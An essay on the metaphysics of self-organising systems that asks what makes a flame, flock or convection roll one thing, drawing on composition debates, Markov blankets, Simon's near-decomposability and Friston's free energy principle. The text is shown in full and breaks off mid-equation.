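# What makes a self-organising system one thing, and whether its boundary depends on the observer

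## When many parts count as one thing

A self-organising system, such as a living cell, candle flame, hurricane or flock of birds, is one whose order arises from the interactions of its parts and not from an outside plan. People treat each of these systems as a single thing. They count flocks, name hurricanes, and regard a candle flame as the same flame two hours after lighting it. Yet matter, energy and influence constantly pass through these systems, and nobody designed their edges. This raises the question of what makes such a system one thing, and whether investigators discover its boundary or draw it themselves. The question also bears on agency, because we must say what belongs to a system before we can say what it does of its own accord.

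Here, a *thing* is a part of the world that counts as one and that an observer can tell apart from its surroundings and follow through time. Its *boundary* is whatever separates what belongs to it from what does not. Skins and membranes are boundaries, but a boundary need not be a surface in space.

A stone is easy to count as one thing because it keeps the same matter for centuries, has a surface that anyone can see and touch, and moves as a whole when thrown. None of these features works as a general test, though, because a flame and a flock also count as single things, and each feature is missing from at least one of them.

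Sameness of matter fails as a test in both directions. Wax vapour and air enter a flame, burn, and leave as hot gas within moments, so the flame at ten o'clock contains practically nothing that was in it at eight. If somebody grinds the stone to sand, all its matter is still there but the stone is gone. A visible surface is also neither necessary nor sufficient. A flock has no skin, and the gaps between its birds are often wider than the birds. Common sense accepts plenty of other scattered things, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Composition* mentions the bikini and the United States. A tarpaulin over a heap of junk gives the heap a continuous surface without turning the junk into one thing. Common motion is not a reliable test either. The birds in a flock wheel and turn together, but passengers asleep in a railway carriage share their motion far more exactly without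 forming one thing. The flame fails this test too, since gas streams upward through it while the flame stays over the wick.

### The special composition question

Peter van Inwagen (1987), in *When Are Objects Parts?*, gave the problem the form philosophers now discuss. He asked what someone would have to do to get several objects, no two of which share a part, to compose something. This is the *special composition question*. Objects compose a further object when they are all parts of it, no two of them overlap, and every part of it shares a part with at least one of them. The bricks of a brick house compose the house, and so do its atoms. An answer would give the conditions under which composition happens without explaining what composition is, just as someone can learn that every number except zero has a reciprocal without knowing what a reciprocal is.

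Most people first answer that parts make up one thing when some kind of bond holds them together. Van Inwagen tests this idea on a handshake. If contact were enough, two people would create a new object by shaking hands and destroy it by letting go. He finds this plainly false, so he considers stronger bonds. In one case, the two people's fingers become paralysed, and nobody can pull them apart without injury. In another, glue bonds their skin. In the last, a surgeon joins the wrists of identical twins so well that there is no fact about which twin some of the cells belong to. In every case, van Inwagen counts two people and no third object. He admits that he cannot derive this verdict from anything more plausible than the verdict itself. Relying on intuition in this way may be good enough for human beings, but it is a weaker guide for flames and fluids, because few people have firm intuitions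 about how many objects a pan of hot water contains.

The question has three standard answers. Universalists hold that any objects at all compose something, nihilists that no objects ever do, and restrictivists that only some do.

Nihilists hold that there are only *simples*, objects without parts. Where other people say there is a dog, a nihilist says there are only simples arranged dogwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011) puts it. Van Inwagen replies that he exists, that he is a material thing, and that he is not a simple.

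Van Inwagen also argues against universalism, the view that any objects compose something, however they are arranged. If their arrangement makes no difference to *whether* they compose something, he reasons, it can hardly make a difference to *which* thing they compose. The atoms that composed van Inwagen ten years ago must therefore still compose him. But those atoms have long since dispersed, so he would now be whatever they compose today, which he supposes is a rarefied shell some eight thousand miles across. The argument assumes that a person is an organism, wholly present at each moment of its life. Anyone who thinks that persisting things extend through time, with a different part at each moment, can resist it, and van Inwagen grants that his conclusion is only conditional for such readers.

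Restrictivism fits common sense, since hardly anyone believes in an object made up of the Eiffel Tower and the Moon, but it has a problem with vagueness. When a worker fits a hammer head to its handle, there seems to be no exact moment when the two begin to compose a hammer. If composition has borderline cases, it can be indefinite whether the bench holds two things (the head and the handle) or three (those two and a hammer). Yet statements of number do not seem to contain any vague words. Van Inwagen credits this point to David Lewis and calls his own restrictivist position uncomfortable because of it. He suggests that philosophers may have to give up the attractive idea that all vagueness lies in language. Self-organising systems make the problem worse because their borderline cases are so common. For example, a flock gathers bird by bird, and a flame flickers before it goes out.

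In his 1990 book *Material Beings*, as summarised by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Inwagen proposed that objects compose something if and only if their joint activity constitutes a life. On this view a cell is one thing, but strictly speaking there are no flames, flocks or stones. McKenzie and Muller (2016) drew on physics instead and proposed that objects compose something if and only if they are in a bound state, which means roughly that forces hold them together and it takes energy to pull them apart. A stone meets this condition. A flock and a flame presumably do not, since no force of attraction ties one bird to another or holds the flame's hot gas together.

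Under universalism, the flock is an object, but so are the flock minus its leftmost bird and the flock plus a candle flame in the next village. A universalist who studies birds still needs a reason to attend to the flock and ignore those other objects. A nihilist still needs to explain why some simples are arranged flockwise and others are not. So whichever view is right, anyone giving an account of self-organising systems has to explain what distinguishes the birds in a flock from an arbitrary collection of birds.

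### Order without a designer

Physicists' favourite example of self-organisation is Rayleigh–Bénard convection, which needs only a thin layer of fluid and a source of heat. When the layer is slightly warmer below than above, heat passes upward by conduction and the fluid as a whole stays still. Buoyancy pushes the warmer, lighter fluid up, but the fluid's viscosity counteracts this force. As *Self-organization, free energy minimization, and optimal grip on a field of affordances* describes, when the temperature difference passes a critical value, buoyancy overcomes viscosity, the resting state becomes unstable, and the fluid begins to turn over in parallel rolls. Warm fluid rises along one side of each roll, cools at the top and sinks along the other side. Under other conditions the fluid forms cells, often close to hexagonal.

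The onset depends on a single quantity, the Rayleigh number:

Ra = gβΔTl³ / (να)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, β measures how much the fluid expands when it warms, ΔT is the temperature difference across the layer, l is the layer's depth, ν is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density, and α is the rate at which heat spreads through the fluid. *An Overview of Emergent Order in Far-from-Equilibrium Driven Systems* gives the critical value as 1708 for a layer whose fluid cannot slip along its boundaries. Because l is cubed, a layer twice as deep needs only an eighth of the temperature difference to reach this value. Once the rolls have formed, physicists can describe the pattern with a few large-scale variables, called *order parameters*, even though the layer contains an enormous number of molecules.

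This example makes the question harder to settle because no designer has said where the system ends. People can settle a dispute about what belongs to a hammer by asking what its maker intended. An experimenter chooses the pan and the heater, but nobody decides where one roll stops and the next begins. Tiny disturbances at the start determine which way the fluid turns at a given spot. Is the one thing a single roll or the whole pattern? Should it include the pan, or the heater that keeps the rolls going?

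The everyday tests work badly on the rolls in a pan of fluid. Contact and fusion would join all the rolls, because the fluid is continuous from one to the next. Grouping the fluid by common motion at a given instant would cut every roll in half and pair each half with the adjacent half of its neighbour. This is because neighbouring rolls turn in opposite directions, so the fluid on both sides of where they meet moves the same way, up or down, while the two sides of a single roll move in opposite ways.

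### Conditional independence and the Markov blanket

One alternative is to look at how the parts of a system carry information about one another. This takes a little probability theory.

A *state variable* is a quantity that records one aspect of a system's condition, such as the temperature at a point in the fluid or the speed of a particular bird. A *probability distribution* over several such variables gives the probability of each combination of values they might take (or, for continuous quantities, of each range of values). Two variables are independent when learning the value of one never helps anyone to guess the other. They are *conditionally independent* given a third when that holds once the third is known:

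p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) p(y | z)

The vertical bar means "given". Schoolchildren with bigger feet tend to read better, because they are older. Given a child's exact age, a teacher should learn little or nothing more about reading ability from shoe size, so age is said to "screen off" shoe size from reading ability.

A *Markov blanket* generalises this screening. It is a set of variables which, once known, makes the variables inside it independent of those outside it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988, in work on networks that represent probabilities as diagrams. In such a diagram each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another when the probabilities of the second depend directly on the value of the first. The variables that send arrows to a given variable are its parents, and those that receive arrows from it are its children. Bruineberg,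 Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, set out Pearl's rule for finding the blanket of a variable x:

blanket of x = parents of x + children of x + the children's other parents

It is easy to see why a variable's parents and children belong in its blanket. Its children's other parents belong there because two unrelated causes become related once someone knows about their common effect. A smoke alarm may sound because there is smoke or because somebody has pressed the test button. Smoke and button-pressing are normally unrelated, but when the alarm is sounding, learning that somebody pressed the button makes smoke much less likely. The button therefore still gives information about the smoke to someone who knows the state of the alarm, so it belongs in the smoke's blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate the rule on a network of twenty variables, using one that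 has two parents, two children and two further parents of those children. Someone who knows these six learns nothing more about it from the remaining thirteen.

Blankets are easy to find, because if a set of variables screens off x, so does any larger set that contains it, and the set of all the other variables in the system always qualifies. A blanket is minimal if removing any variable from it would lose the independence. This minimal blanket is called the *Markov boundary*, although many writers, including Bruineberg and colleagues, use "blanket" only for it. Under mild conditions there is only one, but there can be more when variables duplicate each other. For example, if two thermometers always show the same reading, either can take the other's place in the boundary.

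Pearl's rule also applies only to diagrams without loops, in which no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. This restriction matters for physical systems such as flames and cells, which are full of loops. For example, the heat of a candle flame melts the wax that feeds it. The usual remedy is to give each variable a separate point for each moment, so that the heat at one moment influences the wax at the next and no arrow points back in time.

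The idea extends from single variables to groups. One can sort the variables of a system into *internal* states, *blanket* states and *external* states, meaning those assigned to the inside of a thing, to its boundary and to its surroundings. The smallest case has one variable of each kind. Let all three have mean zero and follow a joint Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, extended to several variables), with these variances on the diagonal and covariances elsewhere:

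| | Internal | Blanket | External |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Blanket | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| External | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its mean, and covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. The internal and external variables have a covariance of 1/4, and the square root of the product of their variances is 3/4. Dividing the first by the second gives a correlation of 1/3, so someone who knows only the internal variable can guess the external one better than someone who knows neither.

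Now suppose the blanket variable is known. For Gaussian variables, the covariance that remains between the other two is their original covariance minus the part that runs through the blanket:

1/4 − (1/2 × 1/2) / 1 = 0

With Gaussian variables, zero covariance means full independence, so the middle variable is a Markov blanket between the other two. The variance of the external variable is 0.75 when neither of the other variables is known. Knowing the internal variable reduces it to about 0.67. Knowing the blanket variable reduces it to 0.5, and knowing the internal variable as well leaves it at 0.5. If the blanket variable is 2, the best guess for the external variable is 1, whatever the value of the internal variable.

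One way to produce these numbers is to make the internal and external variables each equal half the blanket variable plus their own independent noise of variance 1/2. This construction doesn't involve a surface, a membrane or a location. The numbers also don't determine which side is the thing and which is its surroundings, because swapping the labels "internal" and "external" leaves the table unchanged.

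### Which parts belong together, and whose fact that is

Most discussions of what makes a system one thing mix two questions, which parts belong together and whether that grouping is a fact about the system or about someone's description of it. For the three Gaussian variables, the first question has a definite answer. Only the middle variable, the blanket, separates the other two, since conditioning on the external variable still leaves a covariance of 1/3 between the internal variable and the blanket. But someone first chose to describe the system by these three variables, and the calculation doesn't test whether that choice was right.

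Such choices can change the result, as Gershenson and Heylighen show for self-organisation itself in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* They measure disorder by entropy, which is high when a system's probability is spread evenly over many states and low when it is concentrated in a few. In their example, simulated agents start out scattered and motionless, then move at various speeds towards the middle of a swarm. Their positions become more ordered as they gather in one place, but their velocities become less ordered, because they all started at zero and now differ. Whether an observer sees self-organisation or the reverse therefore depends on whether they record positions or velocities.

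Coarse-graining, or replacing many detailed variables with a few summary ones, has the same effect. Their example has four detailed states, a1, a2, b1 and b2, whose probabilities change from 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. Over the four states, entropy rises from 1.72 to 1.97 bits. If the observer groups the a-states together and the b-states together, entropy falls from 1 to 0.97 bits. If the observer instead pairs a1 with b1 and a2 with b2, entropy rises from 0.72 to 1 bit.

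Gershenson and Heylighen conclude that self-organisation is a way of modelling systems and not a class of systems. The example does not require so strong a conclusion. Once the variables are fixed, whether the entropy rises or falls does not depend on what the observer wants, and even on their account, something in the world must correspond to what the observer sees. *Complexity and Information* (2012) gives a more careful account, in which self-organisation depends partly on the observer's purpose but is not purely subjective.

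Convection raises the same issue in a physical system. Pandey, Scheel and Schumacher (2018), in *Turbulent superstructures in Rayleigh-Bénard convection*, simulated strongly heated, turbulent fluid and found large rolls and cells that appear only when the fast fluctuations of temperature and velocity are averaged out. The simulations also showed a separation between the fast, small-scale fluctuations and the slow change of the large pattern. This separation is a feature of the flow and gives a reason to average over some periods and not others, which suggests that the rolls are not just a product of the averaging.

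There is also a dispute about whether a roll causes anything. In *How causal is “circular causality”?*, Schmietendorf (2026) distinguishes a descriptive reading of order parameters, on which a few variables can represent what the fluid does, from a causal reading, on which the large-scale pattern determines how the parts behave. An old objection to the causal reading is that if the molecules' motion causes the roll and the roll causes the molecules' motion, then the motion seems to cause itself. One reply, from the philosopher Mark Bedau, is that the roll affects the molecules only at later moments, and that its influence is just the combined influence of the molecules. Others hold that the roll constrains its parts at the same moment as they compose it, which requires a less familiar notion of cause. Schmietendorf judges that the debate leans towards the reductionist side but is far from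 settled, and that the physics of self-organisation does not decide it.

Markov blankets are open to the same dispute. Bruineberg and colleagues hold that a blanket in Pearl's sense is a feature of the model, not of the system being modelled. Some researchers, above all the neuroscientist Karl Friston with his free energy principle, have treated blankets as the boundaries of physical systems. Agreeing on how to group the parts does not settle the dispute. Two physicists may pick out the same roll in a pan of water, yet one may consider it part of the world and the other a convenient summary of what the water is doing.

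## What it means for a boundary to depend on an observer

A boundary, such as the edge of a convection roll, is *observer-relative* if it depends on a choice made by whoever describes the system. The term covers at least five claims, and only some of them conflict with *realism* about things. Realism is the view that things have the boundaries they have regardless of what anyone thinks.

### Five claims under one name

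A boundary is *conventional* if it exists only because people treat it as a boundary. A county line across an open field is conventional. If everyone forgot about the county, the line would no longer exist, though the field would be unchanged. Realists can accept county lines, since a driver can be wrong about which county she is in, but they cannot claim that the line would exist without people.

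A boundary is *model-relative* if its location depends on the variables and scale used to describe the system. A map with squares a kilometre wide may show one forest, while one with ten-metre squares shows forty woods separated by tracks. Both maps are accurate, and a realist can say that each shows a real pattern of trees. She would disagree only with the further claim that the forest's edge is nothing more than a feature of the map. Markov blankets depend on the choice of variables in this way, as does whether entropy rises or falls in Gershenson and Heylighen's four-state example.

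A purpose can also determine where a boundary goes, which makes the boundary *purpose-relative*. A photographer measuring a candle flame includes only the part that glows. A fire inspector also includes the invisible hot gas above it, which could set light to a curtain. Purpose-relative boundaries are compatible with realism as long as the purpose only selects one of several edges that exist anyway, as it does here.

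Velocity is relative in another way. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at a hundred kilometres an hour relative to the platform, whether or not anyone is there to observe it. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one figure into the other, whereas nobody can work out the positions of the forty woods from the coarse map alone. Some boundaries are *frame-relative* like velocity. When an eddy drifts down a river, the water moves in closed loops relative to a raft drifting beside it, and the outermost loop makes a natural edge. Relative to the bank, the water also moves with the current, so the loops shift or vanish. Realists can accept this, because the edge is a matter of fact once the frame is fixed. Some researchers claim that agency is also relative to a frame.

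Finally, a boundary may be *merely unknown*. An undrilled oil field has limits, and only our knowledge of them depends on us. This claim assumes realism.

An argument for one of these claims is easily mistaken for an argument for another. For example, a boundary that moves when the variables change is model-relative, but this does not show that people made it up.

### Fiat and bona fide boundaries

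In *Fiat and Bona Fide Boundaries*, Smith and Varzi (1997) ask readers to imagine a ball of uniform matter. We can talk about its upper and lower halves, but nothing in the ball marks where one half ends. They call this kind of boundary a *fiat* boundary. A *bona fide* boundary follows a gap in space or a difference in quality, such as a change of material, texture or electric charge. The human body has many bona fide boundaries because it consists of distinct organs and cells. In *The Formal Ontology of Boundaries*, Smith and Varzi say they made the whole classification from a realist perspective.

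Not all fiat boundaries are conventional. No law or treaty is needed for the lines that divide the thigh bone into upper, middle and lower parts in surgical atlases, for the equator, which is defined by geometry, or for the invisible surface between the Grand Canyon and the air above it. People are also rarely free to draw fiat boundaries wherever they like. The North Sea has real shores on most sides and an arbitrary edge where it meets the Atlantic, but Smith and Varzi point out that topography, trade or military strategy usually gives a good reason to draw such an edge in one place rather than another.

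Smith and Varzi also notice a logical difference between the two kinds of boundary. They conclude that Maryland and Pennsylvania each have their own boundary where they meet, and that the two boundaries lie in exactly the same place. The states leave no land between them, so the border cannot be a thin strip belonging to neither, and there is no reason to give it to only one of them. Bona fide surfaces cannot coincide in this way. When two people kiss, their skins come very close but never share a surface.

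The edge of a convection roll doesn't fit this scheme well. Neighbouring rolls share an edge, as Maryland and Pennsylvania do, which suggests a fiat boundary. But the fluid turns clockwise on one side and anticlockwise on the other, which looks like a difference in quality.

Smith and Varzi themselves raise a more serious difficulty. Physics does not describe solid bodies as continuous, so in physical terms the surface of a stone is like a smooth curve that someone has drawn through scattered data points. They accept that such surfaces are then fiat boundaries. If so, nearly every edge that people can see is a fiat boundary, and a stone's surface must differ from a county line in some other way. The obvious candidate is how sharply the physical conditions change across each of them, which is a matter of degree.

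The philosopher John Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, classifies features rather than boundaries. *Intrinsic* features exist independently of what anyone thinks of an object, while *observer-relative* ones exist only because of people's attitudes to it. An object may be intrinsically a stone, but it is a paperweight only because somebody uses it as one. As a rough test, Searle asks whether the feature could exist if there had never been any sentient beings. He adds the correction that the attitudes themselves are intrinsic to the people who have them.

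A fact can be observer-relative in Searle's sense without being a matter of opinion. A twenty-dollar bill is money only because people accept it as money, but anyone who denies that it is money is mistaken. Searle's *Social Ontology* (2006) describes a tribe that builds a wall around its dwellings. The wall decays until only a line of stones remains, but people go on treating the line as a boundary that they must not cross. The wall kept people in or out by its physical structure, while the stones do so only because everybody accepts them as a boundary. A biologist who found a working boundary would therefore have to find out how it worked before deciding whether it was conventional.

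Searle also holds that all functions are observer-relative. Pumping blood is intrinsic to the heart, but calling this its *function* assumes that survival is good. He argues that if people valued glorifying God with thumping noises above all else, they would say that the heart's function was to thump. People often decide what belongs to a system by asking what each part does for the whole, and on Searle's view every boundary they draw this way is purpose-relative.

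Larry Wright proposed an account that would avoid this result. Roughly, pumping blood is the heart's function because the heart pumps blood and is there because it does so. Searle objects that colds spread germs and would not exist if they didn't, yet nobody says that colds are for spreading germs. This counterexample is less decisive than he suggests, since a biologist might well say that coughing serves the virus by spreading it.

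### The problem of the many

From the ground a cloud may seem to have a sharp edge, but it is a swarm of water droplets that thins out gradually. Peter Unger used such cases in 1980 to raise the *problem of the many*, which Lewis (1999), in *Many, but almost one*, takes up. Suppose that only twenty droplets are neither clearly in the cloud nor clearly outside it. Each of them can be counted in or left out, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, collections of droplets that share the same core and have an equal claim to be the cloud. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* breaks the puzzle into claims that each seem true but cannot all be true together. In slightly shortened form they are:

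1. There is exactly one cloud in the sky.
2. Any cloud consists of one of these collections of droplets.
3. The droplets in each collection compose an object.
4. Different collections compose different objects.
5. If one of these objects is a cloud, so are all the others.
6. If two clouds are not identical, there are at least two clouds.

The last five claims imply that there are either more than a million clouds or none, and both results contradict the first claim. Unger concluded that there are no clouds. He drew the same conclusion about nearly every kind of ordinary object, since rusting nails, shedding cats and human beings all have loose parts at their edges too.

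Claim 5 has attracted much of the criticism. Unger supported it with the principle that anything differing minutely from a typical cloud is itself a cloud. But a cloud together with one droplet in somebody's bathtub differs from the cloud by only that droplet, and this scattered object is not a cloud. A better argument for claim 5 is that if exactly one of the million candidates is the cloud, something must determine which one, and nothing seems to. Epistemicists reply that something does, probably the way people use the word "cloud", but that nobody can find out which candidate it is. On their view, the cloud has an exact edge whose location is merely unknown.

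Lewis thinks the vagueness lies in language. Nobody has decided exactly which collections the word "cloud" applies to, and it would have been foolish to try. A sentence can still be true if it is true on every reasonable way of deciding. Each of these ways picks out exactly one candidate, so "there is one cloud" is true. Oddly, this means there is a cloud although no particular collection is definitely the cloud. Lewis compares this to owing somebody a horse without owing any particular horse.

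Lewis also offers a second solution, on which all the candidates are clouds. Any two of them share almost all their droplets, and people often count by something looser than strict identity. For example, if two roads merge for a short stretch, a man who crosses there can cross both by crossing only one road. Counted in a similarly loose way, the million clouds are almost one. This works less well when the candidates differ by more than a few droplets. Fred has only one house, which may or may not include the attached garage. The garage is too big for the candidates with and without it to count as almost identical, so Lewis uses the first solution for that case.

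Another view is that clouds themselves have vague boundaries, whatever we decide about words. *The Thesis of Vague Objects and Unger's Problem of the Many* defends this view by arguing that a thing with a truly vague boundary cannot be embedded within another of the same kind. Lewis answers with a cat that is shedding a thousand hairs, so that there are at least 1,001 precise candidates for being the cat. Adding a vague cat does not remove the precise ones, which are just as catlike, so there would now be at least 1,002 candidates.

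On both of Lewis's solutions, the collections of droplets exist whether or not anyone talks about them. Only the link between the word "cloud" and one of the collections depends on speakers, and a realist can accept this. The indecision is also limited to twenty droplets at the edge, since every reasonable way of making "cloud" precise includes the core. One convection roll and the whole pan, by contrast, differ by most of the water, so they can't be counted as one thing on the grounds that they are nearly identical, and loose usage alone wouldn't explain why people hesitate between them.

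### The argument from vagueness

Lewis also used vagueness to argue for universalism about composition, and Theodore Sider developed the argument further. Korman, in *The Argument from Vagueness*, sets it out like this:

1. If only some objects compose something, there could be a series of cases that runs from objects that definitely compose nothing to objects that definitely compose something, with hardly any difference between one case and the next.
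2. Any such series contains either borderline cases of composition or a sharp cut-off.
3. There cannot be borderline cases.
4. There cannot be a sharp cut-off.
5. Therefore any objects compose something.

A flock that gathers bird by bird would provide such a series. Sider supports premise 4 by arguing that a cut-off would have to be a brute fact. If the birds composed a flock when a metre apart but composed nothing when very slightly further apart, nothing could explain the difference. Ned Markosian accepts brute facts of this kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that they would also solve the problem of the many, since only one collection of droplets would then compose anything. But his view requires a vast number of separate facts about composition that follow no general principle.

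Premise 3 rests on the point about counting that troubled van Inwagen. Borderline composition would make the number of things indefinite, yet statements of number seem to contain no vague words. Logicians can write "there are exactly two concrete things" using little more than "there is", "not", "and" and "is identical to". *Against Vague Existence* (Sider, 2003) argues against the suggestion that "there is" is vague. A word like "bald" is vague because it has several precise candidate meanings, each with a different limit on the number of hairs. For "there is" to have two candidate meanings, there would have to be something that one covers and the other leaves out. But anyone who says there is such a thing has already said that it exists, and so has not described a case where its existence is indefinite.

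Critics have found gaps in the argument. Korman describes a cat with a billion definite parts and one loose part that may or may not still belong to it. It is indefinite whether the billion parts alone compose the cat, but there are definitely a billion and two things: the cat, the loose part and the other parts. Likewise, a bird straying from the edge of an established flock doesn't make the number of things indefinite. The number is indefinite only when a flock is just forming. Merricks also observes in *Composition and Vagueness* that Lewis and Sider both assume all vagueness comes from language. Someone who thinks the world itself can be vague can hold that it is indefinite how many things exist, even though every word in the sentence stating their number is precise.

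Even if the argument succeeds, a realist might want more, because every other collection of birds then exists just as independently of observers as the flock does.

### Counting objects

The philosopher Hilary Putnam drew a different lesson from the fact that people can count objects in more than one way. In a world with three particles, one person counts three objects. Another, who thinks that any particles together compose an object, counts seven: the three particles, the three pairs and the trio. Putnam held that both are right, because the number of objects depends on how people use the word "object", and that there is no further fact about how many the world really contains. He called this *conceptual relativity*.

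This view has some appeal when we consider strange objects. A *snowdiscall* is an object made of snow that can survive being reshaped into anything from a ball to a disc, but not being packed into a brick. Hardly anyone wants to say that a child with a snowball is also holding a snowdiscall. Korman, in *Strange Kinds, Familiar Kinds, and the Charge of Arbitrariness*, reports Ernest Sosa's suggestion that a relativist can avoid saying this, because she holds that material objects exist only relative to a conceptual scheme.

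Lewis can accept all seven objects, but he denies that they are equally good things to talk about. Some are more *natural* than others, meaning that they fit divisions in the world itself, and naturalness helps determine what words refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who points towards a cat and says "that is Edgar's favourite cat". Nothing in her behaviour rules out interpreting all her words so that "that" means the cat-shaped region exactly one metre behind the animal. According to Lewis, she still refers to the cat, because the cat is much more natural than the region.

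Putnam and Lewis disagree most sharply over whether "there is" has a single best meaning. A follower of Putnam can translate "there is an object made of these two particles" as "these two particles exist". Sider objects that this sort of translation changes the meaning, because saying that two things exist is not saying that a third exists as well. The follower of Putnam will reply that there was never anything more to say than that the two particles exist. Neither side can persuade the other without assuming what is in dispute.

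This dispute matters less for self-organising systems than one might expect. Both people agree about where the particles are and how they affect each other, and each can work out what the other's count will be. In this respect, conceptual relativity about number is more like the relativity of velocity than like a county line. Both can also ask which particles interact strongly. Lewis needs some account of what makes one grouping more natural than another, and he admits that naturalness does not always single one out. He writes that there is "no handy joint in nature" among the candidates for the cloud or the shedding cat.

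### Strong and weak coupling

Searle says in passing that causal relations set the boundaries of systems, and his examples include mountains, planets and babies. But everything in a room has some effect on everything else in it, so the strength of the relations must matter. Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed in the 1960s that many complex systems are *nearly decomposable*, meaning that the interactions within each part are much stronger and faster than the interactions between parts. This difference may be the strongest candidate for a natural boundary that doesn't depend on an observer.

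Simon's own illustration was the flow of heat through a building, and a small version shows how the idea works. Four rooms of equal size, A to D, stand in a building that loses no heat to the outside. A thin partition separates A from B, a thicker one separates C from D, and a well-insulated wall divides the first pair from the second. The table gives the strength of the coupling between each two rooms, per hour:

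| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 0.3 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.3 | – |

The temperature of each room changes at a rate that depends on how far it differs from the others:

rate of change of Tᵢ = sum over the other rooms j of kᵢⱼ(Tⱼ − Tᵢ)

Here Tᵢ is the temperature of room i and kᵢⱼ is the entry in the table for rooms i and j. Three differences then shrink exponentially, each at its own rate:

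- between A and B: 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.01 = 2.02 per hour
- between C and D: 2 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.62 per hour
- between the average of A and B and the average of C and D: 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 per hour

The temperature difference between rooms A and B halves about every 21 minutes, and the difference between C and D about every 67 minutes. The difference between the two pairs takes more than 17 hours to halve. Suppose the rooms start at 30, 10, 14 and 6 degrees. After six hours, A and B agree to within a thousandth of a degree and C and D to within a fifth of a degree, but the pairs are still nearly eight degrees apart. For the first hour or so, an observer could predict one pair's temperatures fairly well while ignoring the other pair. Later, the observer could describe each pair by a single temperature.

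None of this depends on anyone's opinion. The thin partition lets through a hundred times as much heat as the insulated wall for the same difference in temperature. But the table does not specify how strong a coupling must be before two rooms count as one part, so the number of parts depends on the threshold someone chooses. A threshold of 2 gives four parts, 0.5 gives three (A with B, and C and D separately), 0.1 gives two, and 0.005 gives one.

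The choice is not completely free, because no threshold groups A with C while leaving out B. As the threshold falls, A joins B first, then C joins D, and the pairs join last. There is also a reason to prefer two parts: the couplings drop thirtyfold from 0.3 to 0.01 but only about threefold from 1 to 0.3, and any threshold in the wider gap gives the same answer. The separation between fast and slow changes that Pandey and colleagues found in turbulent convection is a similar gap. Still, somebody has to adopt the rule "cut at the widest gap", and it fails where no gap is widest. If the couplings in a larger building were 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, each would be half the one before, so no gap would stand out.

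A further problem is that the boundaries depend on which variables someone records. Instead of four room temperatures, someone could record the average of all four, the difference between A and B, the difference between C and D, and the difference between the two pairs. These four numbers describe the building just as completely, but they divide it into four parts that have no influence on each other, and none of those parts is a room. The three rates of 2.02, 0.62 and 0.04 are the same in both descriptions, so they belong to the building rather than the describer, but they do not determine whether its parts are rooms or differences between rooms. A better reason for choosing the rooms is that a radiator can warm room A on its own, while nobody can change the difference between A and B without heating or cooling a room. That reason comes from what people and physical causes can act on separately,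 not from the strength of the couplings.

Convection rolls show that this also happens in physical systems. In a steady pattern of rolls, a drop of dye should spread quickly around the roll it lands in and leak only slowly into the next one, so each roll is a nearly separate part if we track the dye. The rolls are less separate if we track the fluid's motion, because neighbouring rolls turn in opposite directions like meshed gears, and stopping one would soon disturb the others.

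## The claim that whatever persists has a statistical boundary

Simon's method requires someone to decide how strongly two parts must interact before they count as one thing. Conditional independence seems to make this decision unnecessary, because it either holds or fails. Friston's free energy principle, which began as an account of the brain, uses conditional independence as the criterion for being a thing at all.

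Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, assumes that something exists only if it has internal states that are statistically separate from the states outside it. This separation requires a Markov blanket, and the thing consists of its internal states together with the blanket. He calls any such combination a *particle*, whatever its size, so a person is also a particle. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* goes further, proposing speculatively that blankets are "synonymous with existence" in a world where signals depend on distance.

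According to Friston, the states in this definition are mixtures of the blanket states of smaller things, whose own states are mixtures of the blanket states of still smaller things, and so on without end. At the scale of the solar system, a planet is little more than the average condition of its surface. Someone who looks more closely at the Earth finds weather, then cities full of commuters, then the commuters' brains and the cells in them, all with their own blankets.

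To move up a level, Friston groups the variables into particles and drops their internal states, treating their effect on the blankets as noise. He then keeps the slowly changing mixtures of blanket states and treats the fast ones as more noise. The resulting equations have the same form as the original ones, so he can repeat the procedure. This kind of coarse-graining leaves some choices to the modeller. Friston says any system can be divided into particles in many ways, and in his own examples he sets the number of internal states by hand.

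### The argument in steps

The argument that leads from being a thing to keeping track of the world runs roughly as follows:

1. A thing can be told apart from its surroundings.
2. Something can be told apart from its surroundings only if its internal states are conditionally independent of the external states, given the states in between.
3. So every thing has a Markov blanket.
4. A thing that persists is in a steady state, meaning that the probabilities of its states no longer change.
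5. In a steady state, the way a system tends to move is fixed by how probable its states are, apart from a circulating motion that leaves the probabilities alone.
6. Because of the blanket, the average movement of the internal states depends only on the probabilities of internal and blanket states.
7. So the internal states can be read as tracking the external ones.

Step 1 is part of what "thing" means here. Step 2, the requirement of conditional independence, is also a definition, though it is easy to mistake for a discovery. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* describes the blanket as something we use to "stipulatively individuate a system". As a claim about how people tell things apart, step 2 is doubtful. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) points out that X-rays and gravity act directly on neurons inside the brain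 without passing through its physical boundary or the sense organs. People can still tell a brain from an X-ray machine. If we accept step 2, step 3 follows from the definition of a Markov blanket.

Step 4 is an idealisation. The *Mathematical Walkthrough* notes that no organism is in a true steady state, because all organisms age and die. The assumption may still be a good approximation for a cell over a few hours, which is the sort of timescale Friston (2013) had in mind in *Life as we know it*.

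Step 5 is a theorem, and it doesn't depend on blankets. If a system has settled into a steady state, its average motion f can be written as

f = (Γ − Q) ∇ ln p

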